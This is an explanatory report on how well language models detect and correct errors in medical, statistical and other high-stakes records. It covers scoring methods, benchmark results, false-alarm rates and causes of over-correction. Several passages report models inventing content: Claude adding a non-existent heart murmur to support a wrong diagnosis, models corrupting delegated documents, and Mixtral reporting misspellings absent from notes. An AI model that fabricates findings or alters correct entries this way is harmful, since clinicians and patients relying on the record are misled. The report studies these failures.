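# Can language models be trusted to correct high-stakes records?

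## What can go right and wrong when a model corrects a record?

Hospitals, registries, banks and public offices keep records about people and use them to decide on a dose, a benefit or a debt. Many of these records contain errors. *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of US health care organisations in which one in five patients who read a clinical note reported a mistake, and 40% of those who did thought it serious. Correcting such errors by hand takes skilled people a long time, and developers now turn to language models to do it. A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next. When told to correct a record, it writes what a correct version would probably look like. Unless someone connects it to other sources, it has only the record and its training to go on.

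Here is an invented patient record with four entries, next to the truth.

| Entry | In the record | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 103 | 103 |
| Diagnosis | underactive thyroid | underactive thyroid |
| Levothyroxine, daily dose | 500 micrograms | 50 micrograms |
| Date of last thyroid blood test | (blank) | 9 March 2026 |

The recorded dose of 500 micrograms is ten times too high. A model that changes it to 50 has made a right repair. One that changes it to 100 has found the error but replaced it with another, which is a wrong repair. One that leaves it at 500 has missed the error. The age of 103 is unusual but true, so a model that changes it to 83 has changed a clean entry, and one that keeps it has left a clean entry alone. These five outcomes cover everything that can happen to an entry, and *Detection is the central problem in real-word spelling correction* (Wilcox-O'Hearn, 2014) represents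 them as triples of original, error and correction. A wrong repair is (x, y, z), where the true value x became y and the program changed it to z. A changed clean entry is (x, x, y), where x was still correct when the program changed it to y.

The blank date is faulty because the test took place and its date should be there, but nothing in the record shows which day it was. If a model fills in 12 February, it has made an invented correction, which is a replacement value that neither the record nor any other source supports. If it instead leaves the date blank and refers it to a nurse, it abstains. Abstaining is the best it can do here, but scoring the output against the truth will count the blank as a missed error.

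Older error-catching tools rarely make a wrong repair or change a correct entry, because they mostly leave the choice of a new value to a person. A dictionary spell-checker looks for words missing from its list and, as Wilcox-O'Hearn explains, lets the writer pick the replacement. A validation rule, a standard safeguard in official statistics, checks whether a value is in an acceptable set. Morente-Oria (2025), in *Definitions*, distinguishes hard rules, which no true record can break (children cannot be older than their parents), from soft rules, which only mark a value as suspicious. A soft rule might well flag an age of 103, and staff would then correct the value, or accept it and revise the rule. A value that passes may still be wrong. For example, a levothyroxine dose wrongly entered as 100 micrograms would pass any sensible upper limit.

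A language model is more like the other kind of spell-checker that Wilcox-O'Hearn studied, which looks for real words in the wrong place, such as "two" for "too". It treats a word as a likely error when the word's probability in that context is low enough. The same method would flag both the dose of 500 micrograms and the age of 103, because both are improbable, although only one is wrong. Wilcox-O'Hearn found that trigram models, simple language models that predict each word from the two before it, could not reliably catch true errors without introducing many more. Today's models predict text far better, but they still have to distinguish entries that are wrong from those that are only unlikely.

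### Finding an error and knowing the answer

Correcting a record involves three steps: deciding whether it contains an error (detection), finding where the error is (location) and supplying the new value (correction). Statisticians separated these steps long before language models existed. Statistics Netherlands (2008) describes an editing process that locates the faulty records and fields before filling in values. MEDEC, a collection of 3,848 clinical texts that each contain one error or none, likewise sets a model three tasks: flagging whether a text contains an error, identifying the sentence that contains it and rewriting that sentence. *Empowering Tabular Data Preparation with Language Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) treats detection and repair as different kinds of task, because detection sorts existing entries into faulty and clean, whereas repair generates something new.

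Whether it is harder to find an error or to correct it depends on the record. In the spelling experiments, trigram models could tell the intended word from a single similar-looking one with high accuracy, but they did worse when any word in the sentence might be wrong. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning or Recalling?*, found the reverse in a table of US hospitals where almost every error was an x in place of another character. They replaced the hospitals' names and other identifying details with invented ones, building the names from syllables, and gave the table to several models. One of them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had an F1 (a score between 0 and 1, defined below) of 0.73 for finding the damaged identifying entries and only 0.16 for restoring them. With the real details it had scored 1.0 and 0.88. A stray x is easy to spot, but the letter it replaced is hard to guess in a name that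 exists nowhere else. The tenfold dose resembles the spelling case, since a misplaced zero leaves few possible corrections, while the blank date is closer to the invented hospital because the gap is easy to see but hard to fill.

### Flagging, suggesting and overwriting

Whether a model's wrong value enters the record depends on what people let the model do. A model that only flags entries can mark a dose as suspect but can't propose a new one, so its mistakes are limited to missed errors and false alarms. A model that suggests corrections might write "50 micrograms?" beside the dose, but the record changes only if a person accepts the suggestion. A model that overwrites entries changes the record directly.

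How many entries a model can overwrite depends on how the repair is set up. *Collaborative Large and Small Language Models for Accurate and Scalable Data Repair* (2026) defines table repair so that the program may modify only the cells that an error detector has already marked. The age of 103 is then safe as long as the detector doesn't mark it. But a model that returns a whole corrected document rewrites every entry, including those that needed no correction.

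Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how this wider kind of editing affects a document. They gave 19 models pairs of instructions in which the second reverses the first. In one pair, the model had to split a non-profit's accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge the files back in order of date. A model that made no errors would return the original. After 20 such instructions, the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4) had damaged a quarter of the content on average. Most of the damage came from a few large failures rather than many small ones. Weaker models mainly deleted content, while the strongest mainly introduced errors into it, which are harder to notice in a ledger.

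These tasks were restructuring jobs, not corrections, and 20 in a row is a severe test. After two instructions, the same three models still scored between 94 and 97 out of 100. Models have also improved quickly. GPT-4o ended the full run at 14.7, while GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, ended at 71.5, and newer models have come out since. Still, the result shows that a model told to change one thing may change others too.

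### Scoring a corrector

Suppose a model has overwritten its way through 1,000 entries, 100 of them faulty, with these results.

| Outcome | Entries |
|---|---|
| Right repair | 60 |
| Wrong repair | 30 |
| Missed error | 10 |
| Changed clean entry | 9 |
| Clean entry left alone | 891 |

Recall is the share of faulty entries that the model finds (detection) or, more strictly, repairs correctly (correction). The model found 90 of the 100 faulty entries and repaired 60 correctly, so its recall is 0.90 for detection and 0.60 for correction. Precision is the share of the model's changes that were right. Of its 99 changes, 90 were to entries that needed changing and 60 produced the true value, so its precision is 0.91 for detection (90/99) and 0.61 for correction (60/99). F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), and is low if either is low. Here it is 0.90 for detection and 0.60 for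 correction.

The false-change rate is the share of clean entries that the model altered, which here is 9 of 900, or 1%. Whether 1% is tolerable depends on prevalence, the share of entries that were faulty to begin with. In this example, the number of faulty entries fell from 100 to 49, but the model wrote 39 of those 49, and only 10 are old errors.

Researchers who build grammar correctors decided some time ago that a bad correction costs more than a missed one. Ng, Wu and colleagues (2014), in *The CoNLL-2014 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction*, ran a competition on essays by learners of English and replaced F1 with F0.5, which gives precision twice the weight of recall:

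F0.5 = (1 + 0.5²)PR / (R + 0.5²P)

Their reason was that failing to propose a correction "is not as bad as proposing an erroneous correction". *Neural Grammatical Error Correction for Romanian* (2026) still uses F0.5, on the ground that a system should suggest a correction only when it is quite sure.

Any such score for correction depends on how the scorer counts the 30 wrong repairs. Wilcox-O'Hearn and Yang and colleagues count each one both as a false positive, because the change should not have been made in that form, and as an unrepaired error. The figures above follow this rule. Other researchers count a wrong repair only as a missed error and reserve "false positive" for clean entries that the model changed. Under that rule, the model has 9 false positives instead of 39, and its precision becomes 60/69.

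| Correction score | Wrong repair is also a false positive | Wrong repair is only a missed error |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| Recall | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| F1 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| F0.5 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Recall is the same under both rules because the 30 entries remain wrong either way. But the second rule gives a model that writes 30 invented values the same score as a model that leaves those entries alone. Under the first rule, leaving them alone would raise precision from 0.61 to 0.87. The second rule also raises F0.5 more than it raises F1, so using it defeats much of the purpose of choosing F0.5 to punish bad corrections.

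Both rules appear in current work, sometimes in the same paper. *TABCLEAN* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which language models write programs that clean tables. It defines precision by the first rule, as the fraction of changed cells that are correct repairs. Its description of the experiments uses the second rule, under which a faulty cell that receives another wrong value remains a false negative, and only changes to clean cells count as false positives. The paper reports a precision of 1.00 on five of six tables.

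Yang and colleagues rescored the system's output for one of the five, a table of biomedical articles called Rayyan. Of the system's 498 changes, 461 matched the reference standard (the set of answers used to check the model), a precision of 0.93. The counting rule may explain the difference in precision, but it cannot explain the difference in recall, which was 0.85 in the original report and 0.57 (461 out of 808) in the rescoring. The two evaluations must therefore have differed in some other way too.

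A similar dispute exists in grammar scoring. ERRANT, a widely used scoring program, counts a wrong replacement as both a false positive and a missed error. *CLEME* (2023) argues that this overstates the number of missed errors, and counts only the false positive. In the example above, that would raise recall to 60/70, or 0.86, and leave precision at 0.61.

MEDEC has a different gap, because Ben Abacha and colleagues compute its correction scores only for texts where both the reference and the model supply a correction. If a model changes a note that was already correct, the mistake lowers its detection accuracy but doesn't affect its correction score. The five raw counts are more useful than the scores for comparing two correctors.

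### When the correction is worse than the error

None of these measures takes harm into account. Changing the dose from 500 micrograms to 75 is wrong by every rule, but it still makes the patient much safer. A wrong correction can also make a record more dangerous, partly because it looks plausible. A pharmacist would probably ring the ward about a daily dose of 500 micrograms for a woman of 103, but not about 100, even though that is twice what she should take. Similarly, the blank date is easy to spot, but nobody would notice if it were wrongly filled in as 12 February. Since a language model produces what is probable, its wrong values will tend to look plausible.

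Overwriting also destroys evidence. The figure 500 is a clue that the true value is 50, because an extra zero is a common mistake. Replacing 500 with 100 removes that clue unless someone has kept the earlier version. Ordinary software can do the same damage. Yang and colleagues found signs that a spreadsheet program had converted other values in the Rayyan table to dates. A page range of 70-6 had become Jun-70, and a journal's identifying number, which the medical index PubMed gives as 0003-3022, appeared as Mar-22. A reader could work out the page range from Jun-70, but nobody could recover the full identifying number from Mar-22 alone.

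Later users also trust an entry once someone has "corrected" it. Statistics Canada's *Quality Guidelines* warn that people often assume changes made during editing are corrections. The guidelines add that editing arguably reaches a point where it introduces as many errors as it removes, and advise staff to identify that point and stop there.

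## How well do models find and fix errors in medical records?

Researchers who test models on medical records usually report how many errors the models find, but much less often how many error-free records they flag. For MEDEC, the collection that most of this work relies on, readers have to calculate this second figure themselves. By that calculation, one well-known model flags more than half of the error-free notes.

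### MEDEC and its first results

Ben Abacha and colleagues made 3,360 of MEDEC's 3,848 texts from medical exam questions, each of which describes a patient and offers several answers. Four annotators with medical backgrounds wrote either the right answer or a wrong one into the description, which then reads like a short clinical note. The other 488 texts are real notes from three University of Washington hospital systems. Medical students left half of these unchanged and put one wrong term into each of the rest, making sure it contradicted at least two other parts of the note. A careful reader could therefore, in principle, catch those errors from the text alone.

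The errors fall into five types: diagnosis, management (the next step in the patient's care), treatment, pharmacotherapy (the choice of drug) and causal organism (the microbe behind an infection). The models were told that each text contained at most one error and asked to check every sentence.

The test set has 925 texts, 475 with errors and 450 without. In late 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate of nine models at telling them apart, scoring 70.2%. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 67.5%. Two doctors, who worked on 569 of the same texts, scored 79.6% and 71.6%. These scores are less impressive than they look, because a program that flagged every text would have scored 51.4%. The models are also two years old, so their scores are now mostly of historical interest, but the mistakes they made are still instructive.

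### How many clean notes did the models flag?

Accuracy gives a missed error and a false alarm the same weight. In Ben Abacha and colleagues' tests, o1-preview had much higher recall than the doctors but lower accuracy. They concluded that it "hallucinated error presence in many cases" but did not say how many. The figures that follow are calculated from their tables, which give each model's overall accuracy and its recall for each type of error.

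o1-preview flagged 168 of the 174 texts with a diagnosis error, 157 of 168 with a management error, 54 of 58 with a treatment error, 55 of 57 with a drug error and all 18 with the wrong organism. That makes 452 of the 475 faulty texts. Its accuracy means that it judged 624 of the 925 texts correctly, so only 172 of its correct judgements can have been about clean texts. It must have flagged the other 278. The separate scores for naming the faulty sentence lead to the same 172, which is a useful check. The same steps work for Claude.

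| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty texts flagged (of 475) | 297 | 452 |
| Faulty texts flagged at the right sentence | 255 | 396 |
| Clean texts flagged (of 450) | 98 | 278 |
| Recall | 63% | 95% |
| Precision | 75% | 62% |
| Share of clean texts flagged | 22% | 62% |

Two models behaved very differently on MEDEC even though their accuracy differed by less than three points. o1-preview missed almost no errors, but it flagged 79% of the texts. Claude raised far fewer false alarms but missed 178 errors. Half the texts in MEDEC contain errors. In records where errors are rarer, a larger share of either model's flags would be false.

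The doctors' false alarm rates are harder to work out, because the doctors read only part of the test set. If that part had the same mix of texts as the whole, the first doctor found about 81% of the errors and flagged about 22% of the clean texts, and the second found 71% and flagged 28%. On this rough estimate, Claude raised false alarms about as often as the first doctor but missed twice as many errors.

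o1-preview did worst on the real hospital notes, where its accuracy was 58%, against 73% on the exam-based texts. Cai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Train-Time and Test-Time Computation in Large Language Models for Error Detection*, counted 311 faulty and 286 clean texts in the exam-based part of the test set, which leaves 164 of each among the hospital notes. o1-preview judged 189 of those 328 notes correctly. Since it missed only 23 errors in the whole test set, it must have found at least 141 here, and so at most 48 of its correct judgements were about clean notes. It therefore flagged at least 116 of the 164 clean hospital notes, or 71%.

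Ben Abacha and colleagues suggest that o1-preview may have seen texts like the exam questions in training, whereas the hospital notes were private. That may be part of the reason, but Claude and one of the doctors did better on the hospital notes than on the exam texts (75% versus 68% for Claude).

### Is the correction right?

MEDEC scores each corrected sentence by averaging three measures of its similarity to a reference sentence. ROUGE-1 counts the words the two sentences share, while BERTScore and BLEURT use trained language models to estimate how close the sentences are in meaning. Oddly, Claude, the best model at detection, came last at correction with 0.28, just behind Phi-3, a much smaller model. Even one of the doctors scored 0.45, below the small model GPT-4o-mini at 0.53.

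Length partly explains this, because every extra word lowers the overlap score, even if it is sensible. Claude tended to add an explanation to its corrections, and the lower-scoring doctor wrote longer corrections than the other doctor.

ROUGE-1 can also score a correct synonym only slightly higher than the original error. In one text the reference diagnosis is Bruton agammaglobulinemia, an inherited immune disorder. GPT-4, o1-preview and one of the doctors wrote "X-linked agammaglobulinemia", another name for the same disorder. Their version shares 16 of the reference sentence's 17 words, which gives a ROUGE-1 of 0.94 if "X-linked" counts as one word. The faulty original, with the wrong diagnosis of common variable immunodeficiency, shares 15 words and would score 0.86. The gap is small because most of the score comes from words that didn't need correcting.

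A wrong correction can score well for the same reason. In *MedGuards*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a correction that attributes symptoms to hepatitis A when the reference attributes them to the parasitic worm *Schistosoma mansoni*, yet eight of the ten words match. They propose a score that combines the usual average with the share of the reference's key medical terms that appear in the correction. This would penalise the hepatitis answer, but it would not help with the Bruton case unless someone had listed the synonym as an acceptable key term.

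Some of the corrections that Ben Abacha and colleagues print are worse than these scores suggest. One note gives a diagnosis of aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, for a young man who had collapsed while playing baseball, and records that he had no audible murmur. The right diagnosis was hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle. Claude kept the wrong diagnosis and changed the note to say that a murmur was present, explaining that aortic stenosis typically produces one. This invented finding replaced a piece of evidence against the wrong diagnosis.

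In another note, GPT-4 lowered a woman's recorded pulse from 120 to 100 beats a minute. Given a slightly different prompt, it instead deleted vitamin B12 from the supplements she had received, as did several other models, including o1-preview. The error that the annotators had inserted was elsewhere. According to the reference answer, the note should have referred the patient for an endoscopy instead of recording a stool test. Neither doctor agreed. One judged the note correct, and the other wanted a test for human papillomavirus. So at least one of MEDEC's reference answers is open to dispute, and one of the doctors would have agreed with a model that left this note unchanged.

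### Later systems and newer models

Cai and colleagues tested eight models on the exam-based part of MEDEC, with worked examples of each error type in the prompt. Their scoring rule was stricter than MEDEC's and gave a model credit for a faulty text only if it identified both the faulty sentence and the type of error. OpenAI's o1 had an accuracy of 63%, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 57% each, and GPT-4 48%. A program that marked every text as error-free would also have scored 48%. The precision of these four models ranged from 0.46 to 0.62, so false alarms were common.

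Cai and colleagues made precision their main measure because, they argued, quality control should find as many errors as possible. But precision doesn't measure missed errors, so recall would have suited that goal better. They also combined several models' answers statistically, which raised accuracy to 69%. They compare this with GPT-4's 48%, but the combination was only six points more accurate than o1 alone.

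MedGuards, the system behind the keyword score, splits the work among several copies of a model. Two copies read the note separately and decide whether it contains an error. If they disagree, a third decides after reading their reasoning and stated confidence. The same procedure then identifies the faulty sentence, and a final copy rewrites it. The system needs no extra training, and it improved detection on MEDEC for several quite different models.

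| Detection accuracy on MEDEC | Model alone | With MedGuards |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro | 70% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59% | 71% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53% | 68% |

The gain was even larger for finding the sentence with the error, where Doubao's score rose from 32% to 72%. The best detection score falls between those of MEDEC's two doctors. As before, though, accuracy doesn't show how often a system raises false alarms. One that classifies 77% of these texts correctly could still flag nearly half of the clean ones if it missed no errors. The design may also prevent fewer false alarms than it seems to, because the first two readers run on the same underlying model and may well flag the same correct sentence, which the third copy would then not check.

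MEDEC covers only English and five types of error. *MedErrBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to Chinese and Arabic and added five more types: physiology, histology (the microscopic structure of tissue), anatomy, epidemiology and the interpretation of laboratory values. An example of the last type is reading a normal HbA1c (a blood sugar marker) of 5.2% as a sign of diabetes. As in MEDEC, most notes were made by writing a right or wrong answer into an exam question. Practising clinicians supplied cases for the error types the questions did not cover.

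Models did notably worse outside English. Harder material probably doesn't explain the gap, because annotators rated 65% of the English items as hard, compared with 23% of the Chinese and 16% of the Arabic items. Most Arabic items required recalling a fact, while 91% of the English items required several steps of reasoning.

The project also shows how hard it is to build a clean test. Language models turned the questions into notes, and people then reviewed the notes. Clinicians found wrong labels on 7.5% of the English test items, mostly because someone had confused management with treatment. They found problems in 5% to 6.5% of the Chinese items and about 12% of the Arabic ones, including outdated procedures and corrections that did not apply. With faults this common, a false-alarm rate of a few per cent would be hard to measure unless the reviewers caught nearly all of them.

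*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) includes the newest models with published MEDEC results covered here. It is a collection of 30 medical tests, including 597 MEDEC notes. Other language models graded the open-ended answers, usually with two judges for each, because word overlap fails on synonyms and abbreviations. GPT-5.2 came first on the open-ended tests, which include MEDEC, with a win rate of 0.64, meaning that it came out ahead in 64% of pairwise comparisons with the other models, averaged over the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a win rate of 0.50 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview 0.47.

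A win rate ranks models without showing how good any of them is or how many clean notes each one flagged. Warner and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash, used as a judge, was far too lenient when it had to give a numerical score. They also noticed that some newer models could correct poor reference answers, which they called both a benefit and an issue. MEDEC still seems to leave models room to improve, since AIMS's *MedHELM MEDEC*, a Stanford page with results for 13 models on 597 notes, lists it as not saturated.

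### Real errors in radiology reports

In all these tests, people inserted the errors deliberately. In *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) instead used errors that radiologists had made in their ordinary work. They collected 4,480 reports that staff at a hospital in Wenzhou, China, had later amended. They excluded controversial reports, reports amended because of a misdiagnosis, and reports where someone had to look at the images again to confirm the error. This left 1,363 reports, about three in ten of those collected, with 1,551 errors.

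Eight models checked 1,263 of these reports for errors. DeepSeek-R1 found 89% of the errors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 85% and GPT-4, the weakest, 65%. The two best models were then compared with eight human readers on a mix of 100 error-free reports and the remaining 100 faulty ones, which contained 120 errors.

| Reader | Errors found | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80% | 4% |
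| Junior radiologists | 80% | 1% |
| Senior radiologists | 78% | 0% |
| Doctors from other specialties | 66% | 13% |
| Non-physicians | 38% | 17% |

An experienced radiologist also reviewed the corrections the two models proposed for the errors they found, and accepted 95% of DeepSeek-R1's and 91% of Claude's. If the 95% holds for this set, DeepSeek-R1 found and properly corrected about 79% of the errors. The rejected suggestions involved things like specialist terms, general conclusions and individual writing habits. Under the prompt's instructions, the models could suggest changes but not modify the report itself.

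These results are much better than any on MEDEC, especially the false-positive rates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was tested on both datasets, flagged 22% of the clean texts in MEDEC but only 4% of the error-free Wenzhou reports. The kind of error is probably the main reason. MEDEC's errors are mistakes of medical judgement, and a model can find something to question in the management of almost any patient. The Wenzhou errors are mostly slips in the text, such as an omission, a superfluous statement or a wrong location, and the prompt told the models to look only for five listed kinds.

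The exclusions left only errors that a reader can recognise without seeing the scan. The study therefore can't show whether a model would catch a report that is fluent and consistent but wrong, which is often the more dangerous kind of mistake.

DeepSeek-R1 also had an advantage over the others because it had helped to prepare the answers. A junior radiologist marked the errors first, language models including DeepSeek-R1 then pointed out possible further ones, and a senior radiologist made the final decision. The reference standard could therefore include errors that only DeepSeek-R1 had noticed, but not errors that only a human reader in the later test would have noticed. Nobody knows how much this raised its score. On 200 English reports, half of them with errors that the researchers had inserted, its lead over Claude almost disappeared. It found 139 of the 148 errors and Claude found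 137. This is consistent with the annotation having helped it, but its training on Chinese text could also explain the difference.

Zhou and colleagues also refined their prompt on 100 reports from the test set, so the 83% on separate reports is more reliable than the 89%.

The false-positive rates come from only 100 error-free reports, so a rate of 3% means three reports. By the Wilson method, which Zhou and colleagues use for their other intervals, that is compatible with a true rate between 1% and 8.5%. The senior radiologists raised no false alarms, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.7%. The study shows that the two models raise fewer false alarms than people without radiology training, but it is too small to show that they match radiologists. On the English reports, the article's table gives a false-positive rate of 4% for Claude and 5% for DeepSeek-R1, although its text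 says DeepSeek-R1's was lower.

DeepSeek-R1 also did not beat the senior radiologists on clinically significant errors. It found 80% of them, and they found 81%. Its overall lead came from insignificant errors, of which it found 91% and they found 71%. It found only 10 of 19 additions, which are statements that should not have been in the report, while the best radiologists found 17. The errors it missed included standard phrases for a normal result that someone had left in the report by mistake.

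### Errors that GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 missed

Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026) reached a much more negative conclusion in *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, which appeared two months before the Wenzhou study. They translated 256 hospital radiology reports from German into English and made four versions of each, with a different kind of error in each version. They asked the two models whether each report contained an error and, if so, which kind. GPT-4.1 detected 66.5% of the errors and Llama 3.3 detected 54%.

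The results varied a great deal with the kind of error. The table pools the published rates for CT, MRI and X-ray reports.

| Inserted error | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction that affects the diagnosis | 79% | 67% |
| Inappropriate recommendation | 78% | 66% |
| Finding in the wrong part of the body | 68% | 52% |
| Physiologically impossible finding | 41% | 31% |

An example of an impossible finding is "metal calcifications" in the brain, which a radiologist would reject at once. Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues write that the models miss more than 90% of such findings. That figure comes from the MRI reports, where both models did worst, and it includes errors that a model detected but put in the wrong category. GPT-4.1 flagged about two in five of the reports with an impossible finding. Detection matters more than the category if a tool only has to draw a radiologist's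 attention to a report.

They explain the pattern by saying that language models predict likely words, which helps with formulaic errors but does not supply medical knowledge. A simpler explanation may be that the models mainly check whether a report is consistent. That would catch contradictions and unsuitable recommendations, which show up when one part of the report is compared with another, but it could miss "metal calcifications", which need not conflict with any other sentence. The study did not test either explanation.

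The test also could not measure a false-alarm rate, because every report given to the models contained an error. A model that always answered yes would have scored 100%. Two radiologists confirmed that the errors were plausible and could have clinical consequences, but no radiologist took the test, so there is no human score for comparison.

Part of the gap between the two studies must come from differences in the errors they tested. The Wenzhou set had no category for impossible findings, the errors that pulled the average down most here. But these differences can't explain the whole gap, because GPT-4 found 85% of the wrong locations in Wenzhou, while the newer GPT-4.1 found only 68% of the misplaced findings here.

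The two studies used very different prompts. Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues used a plain one, without examples or medical context, to measure what the models do by default, and they warn that their results are not an upper limit. Zhou and colleagues told the models to act as radiologists, described the five kinds of error, gave examples, and asked for a sentence-by-sentence review with a check of every anatomical site. They revised this prompt until the models stopped improving. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 85% of the errors with their prompt, compared with 52% without examples in an earlier study they cite, but that study used Chinese ultrasound reports and theirs used other kinds of report.

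The choice of model also mattered. With the same careful prompt, results in Wenzhou ranged from 65% to 89% depending on the model. Neither study tested one model with both kinds of prompt on the same reports, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed. To learn how a model will do on its own reports, a hospital would have to test that model with the prompt it plans to use, and include enough error-free reports to count the false alarms.

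## Why do models change entries that were already right?

A hospital that counts false alarms learns how often a model flags correct text, but not why. The reason matters more once the model can edit the record, because a false alarm can then lead it to change a correct entry. This is called over-correction, a term that also covers changing more than is needed to fix an error.

Researchers have proposed three causes. A request to correct a text implies that something in it is wrong, so the model may keep looking until it finds something to change. Language models also favour common, fluent wording, and may replace a correct but rarer form with it. A model may also lack a fixed standard for when to leave a text alone. Besides these changes, which are intended as corrections, models can introduce errors by accident when they write out a whole document again.

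### Edits to error-free paragraphs

Kai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLFEC*, measured over-correction directly. They collected and checked Chinese professional texts on current affairs, finance, law and medicine, then added errors. A language model inserted wrong words, punctuation and facts, and annotators wrote the grammatical errors. One paragraph about a cybersecurity law, for example, ended up with a maximum fine of 300,000 yuan instead of 500,000, a wrong particle and a missing full stop.

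The paragraphs fall into four groups, or splits: those with language errors, those with a factual error, those with both and those with none. Kai and colleagues measured each model's edit rate, the number of edits it made per 100 characters. A perfect corrector would make as many edits as there are errors, so its edit rate on the error-free paragraphs would be 0. The table gives the results for four large Chinese models with a plain prompt and no web search.

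| Edits per 100 characters | Both kinds of error | Language errors only | Factual error only | No errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct number | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.34 |

As the errors disappeared, the models' edits fell by only about a third to a half. At 0.33 edits per 100 characters, a model makes about one and a half unnecessary changes in a paragraph of 466 characters, the average length in the dataset. The models Kai and colleagues tested made between 0.15 and 1.15 edits per 100 characters of error-free text, depending on the model and method.

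Copying mistakes can't explain these edits. The large models returned a list of passages to change, with a replacement and a reason for each, instead of writing the paragraphs out again. When they changed text that had no obvious errors, their reasons were often vague, such as "more formal" or "more standard".

Some of the changes may have been harmless, since the scoring counts every edit to an error-free paragraph as unnecessary, even if both versions are acceptable. But few are likely to have fixed real errors, because Kai and colleagues repeatedly ran models over the texts while building the dataset, and annotators reviewed the models' suggestions.

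The error-free paragraphs are probably also closer to real professional text than those with errors. The dataset as a whole has 49 errors per 10,000 characters. Kai and colleagues also ran three commercial proofreading products on two million characters of published text, mainly from Chinese government websites. Annotators confirmed an average of only about four errors per 10,000 characters for each product. The products must have missed some errors, but a corrector working on such text would still mostly read passages that need no change.

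### Does the request presuppose an error?

Kai and colleagues think models look for things to change in order to complete the task. They point out that precision fell as the text got cleaner. When GLM-4.7 could search the web, for instance, its precision was 0.72 on paragraphs with both language and factual errors, 0.64 on those with only language errors, and 0.53 on those with only a factual error.

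However, precision falls when real errors are rarer, even if a model makes no more unnecessary edits. The drop was also less consistent than Kai and colleagues suggest, because some models had slightly higher precision on paragraphs with only language errors than on paragraphs with both kinds of error.

A better test is whether models make more wrong edits per 100 characters when the text has no errors, and the published figures suggest that they do. With the plain prompt, GLM-4.7 made 0.64 edits per 100 characters on the paragraphs with both kinds of error, and 44% of these were wrong. That is about 0.28 wrong edits per 100 characters, compared with 0.33 on the error-free paragraphs. By the same calculation, the rate rises by between 0.03 and 0.08 for the other three models. The true rise in changes to correct text must be larger, because the wrong edits in the first group include failed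 repairs of real errors. So models seem to change more correct text when there are fewer real errors to repair. But this can't explain most of the unnecessary edits, because the models made nearly as many wrong edits in paragraphs with plenty of errors.

A study of clinical notes contains clearer examples of a model reporting errors because it was asked to find them. Sarwar, Jimeno Yepes and Cavedon (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of the Quality of Textual Data on Feature Representation*, asked Mixtral, an older open model, to list the misspelt words in progress notes from Australian aged-care homes. One note said that a resident "became angry during an activity", and Mixtral reported the misspelling "angly". Another said that a resident "refused to get out of bed", and it reported "refuced". Neither misspelling was in the notes. A preference for common words can't explain this, because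 the model replaced common words with ones that don't exist.

The wording of a request has a modest effect. Park, Do and Lee (2025), in *Leveraging What's Overfixed*, gave GPT-3.5 two prompts for correcting essays by learners of English. One told it to keep the original sentence structure as far as possible. The other left this out and told it to "find as many errors as you can". On the CoNLL-2014 test, the second prompt raised recall from 0.54 to 0.58 and lowered precision from 0.59 to 0.55, but it is unclear which of the two differences in wording mattered. Even with the more cautious prompt, about four in ten of the model's edits were wrong.

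Training makes a bigger difference. Staruch, Graliński and Dzienisiewicz (2025), in *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction*, trained the model Gemma 2 on pairs of original and corrected sentences, and varied how many of the originals contained an error. They made more error-free examples by pairing corrected sentences with themselves, so that the right response was to change nothing.

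| Training sentences with an error | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| About two thirds | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| About 40% | 0.71 | 0.53 |

A model was more likely to make a wrong change when it was trained only on sentences that needed correction than when its training data also included error-free ones. This is the best evidence that expecting an error causes over-correction, because the model and the source of the sentences stayed the same. Developers of earlier grammar correctors often removed error-free sentences from the training data on purpose, because those systems corrected too little. Staruch and colleagues argue that language models should be trained with error-free sentences included.

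The experiment is limited as a test of over-correction because its precision scores don't directly show how many correct sentences each version of the model changed. About two thirds of the test sentences contained errors, and wrong repairs of those errors also lower precision.

### A preference for common and fluent wording

Staruch and colleagues attribute over-correction mainly to fluency. Models learn to predict likely words, and later training to follow instructions gives them more freedom in how they write. This helps them improve someone's style but hinders minimal-edit correction, which aims to change only what is wrong.

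In the clinical notes, Mixtral marked several correct medical terms and abbreviations as misspellings, including "perianal", "obs" (observations), "RN" (registered nurse) and "mane" ("in the morning" on a prescription). These forms are routine in a nursing home but rare in ordinary English, which may be why the model flagged them. Replacing them with everyday words would damage the parts of the note that carry the most clinical information.

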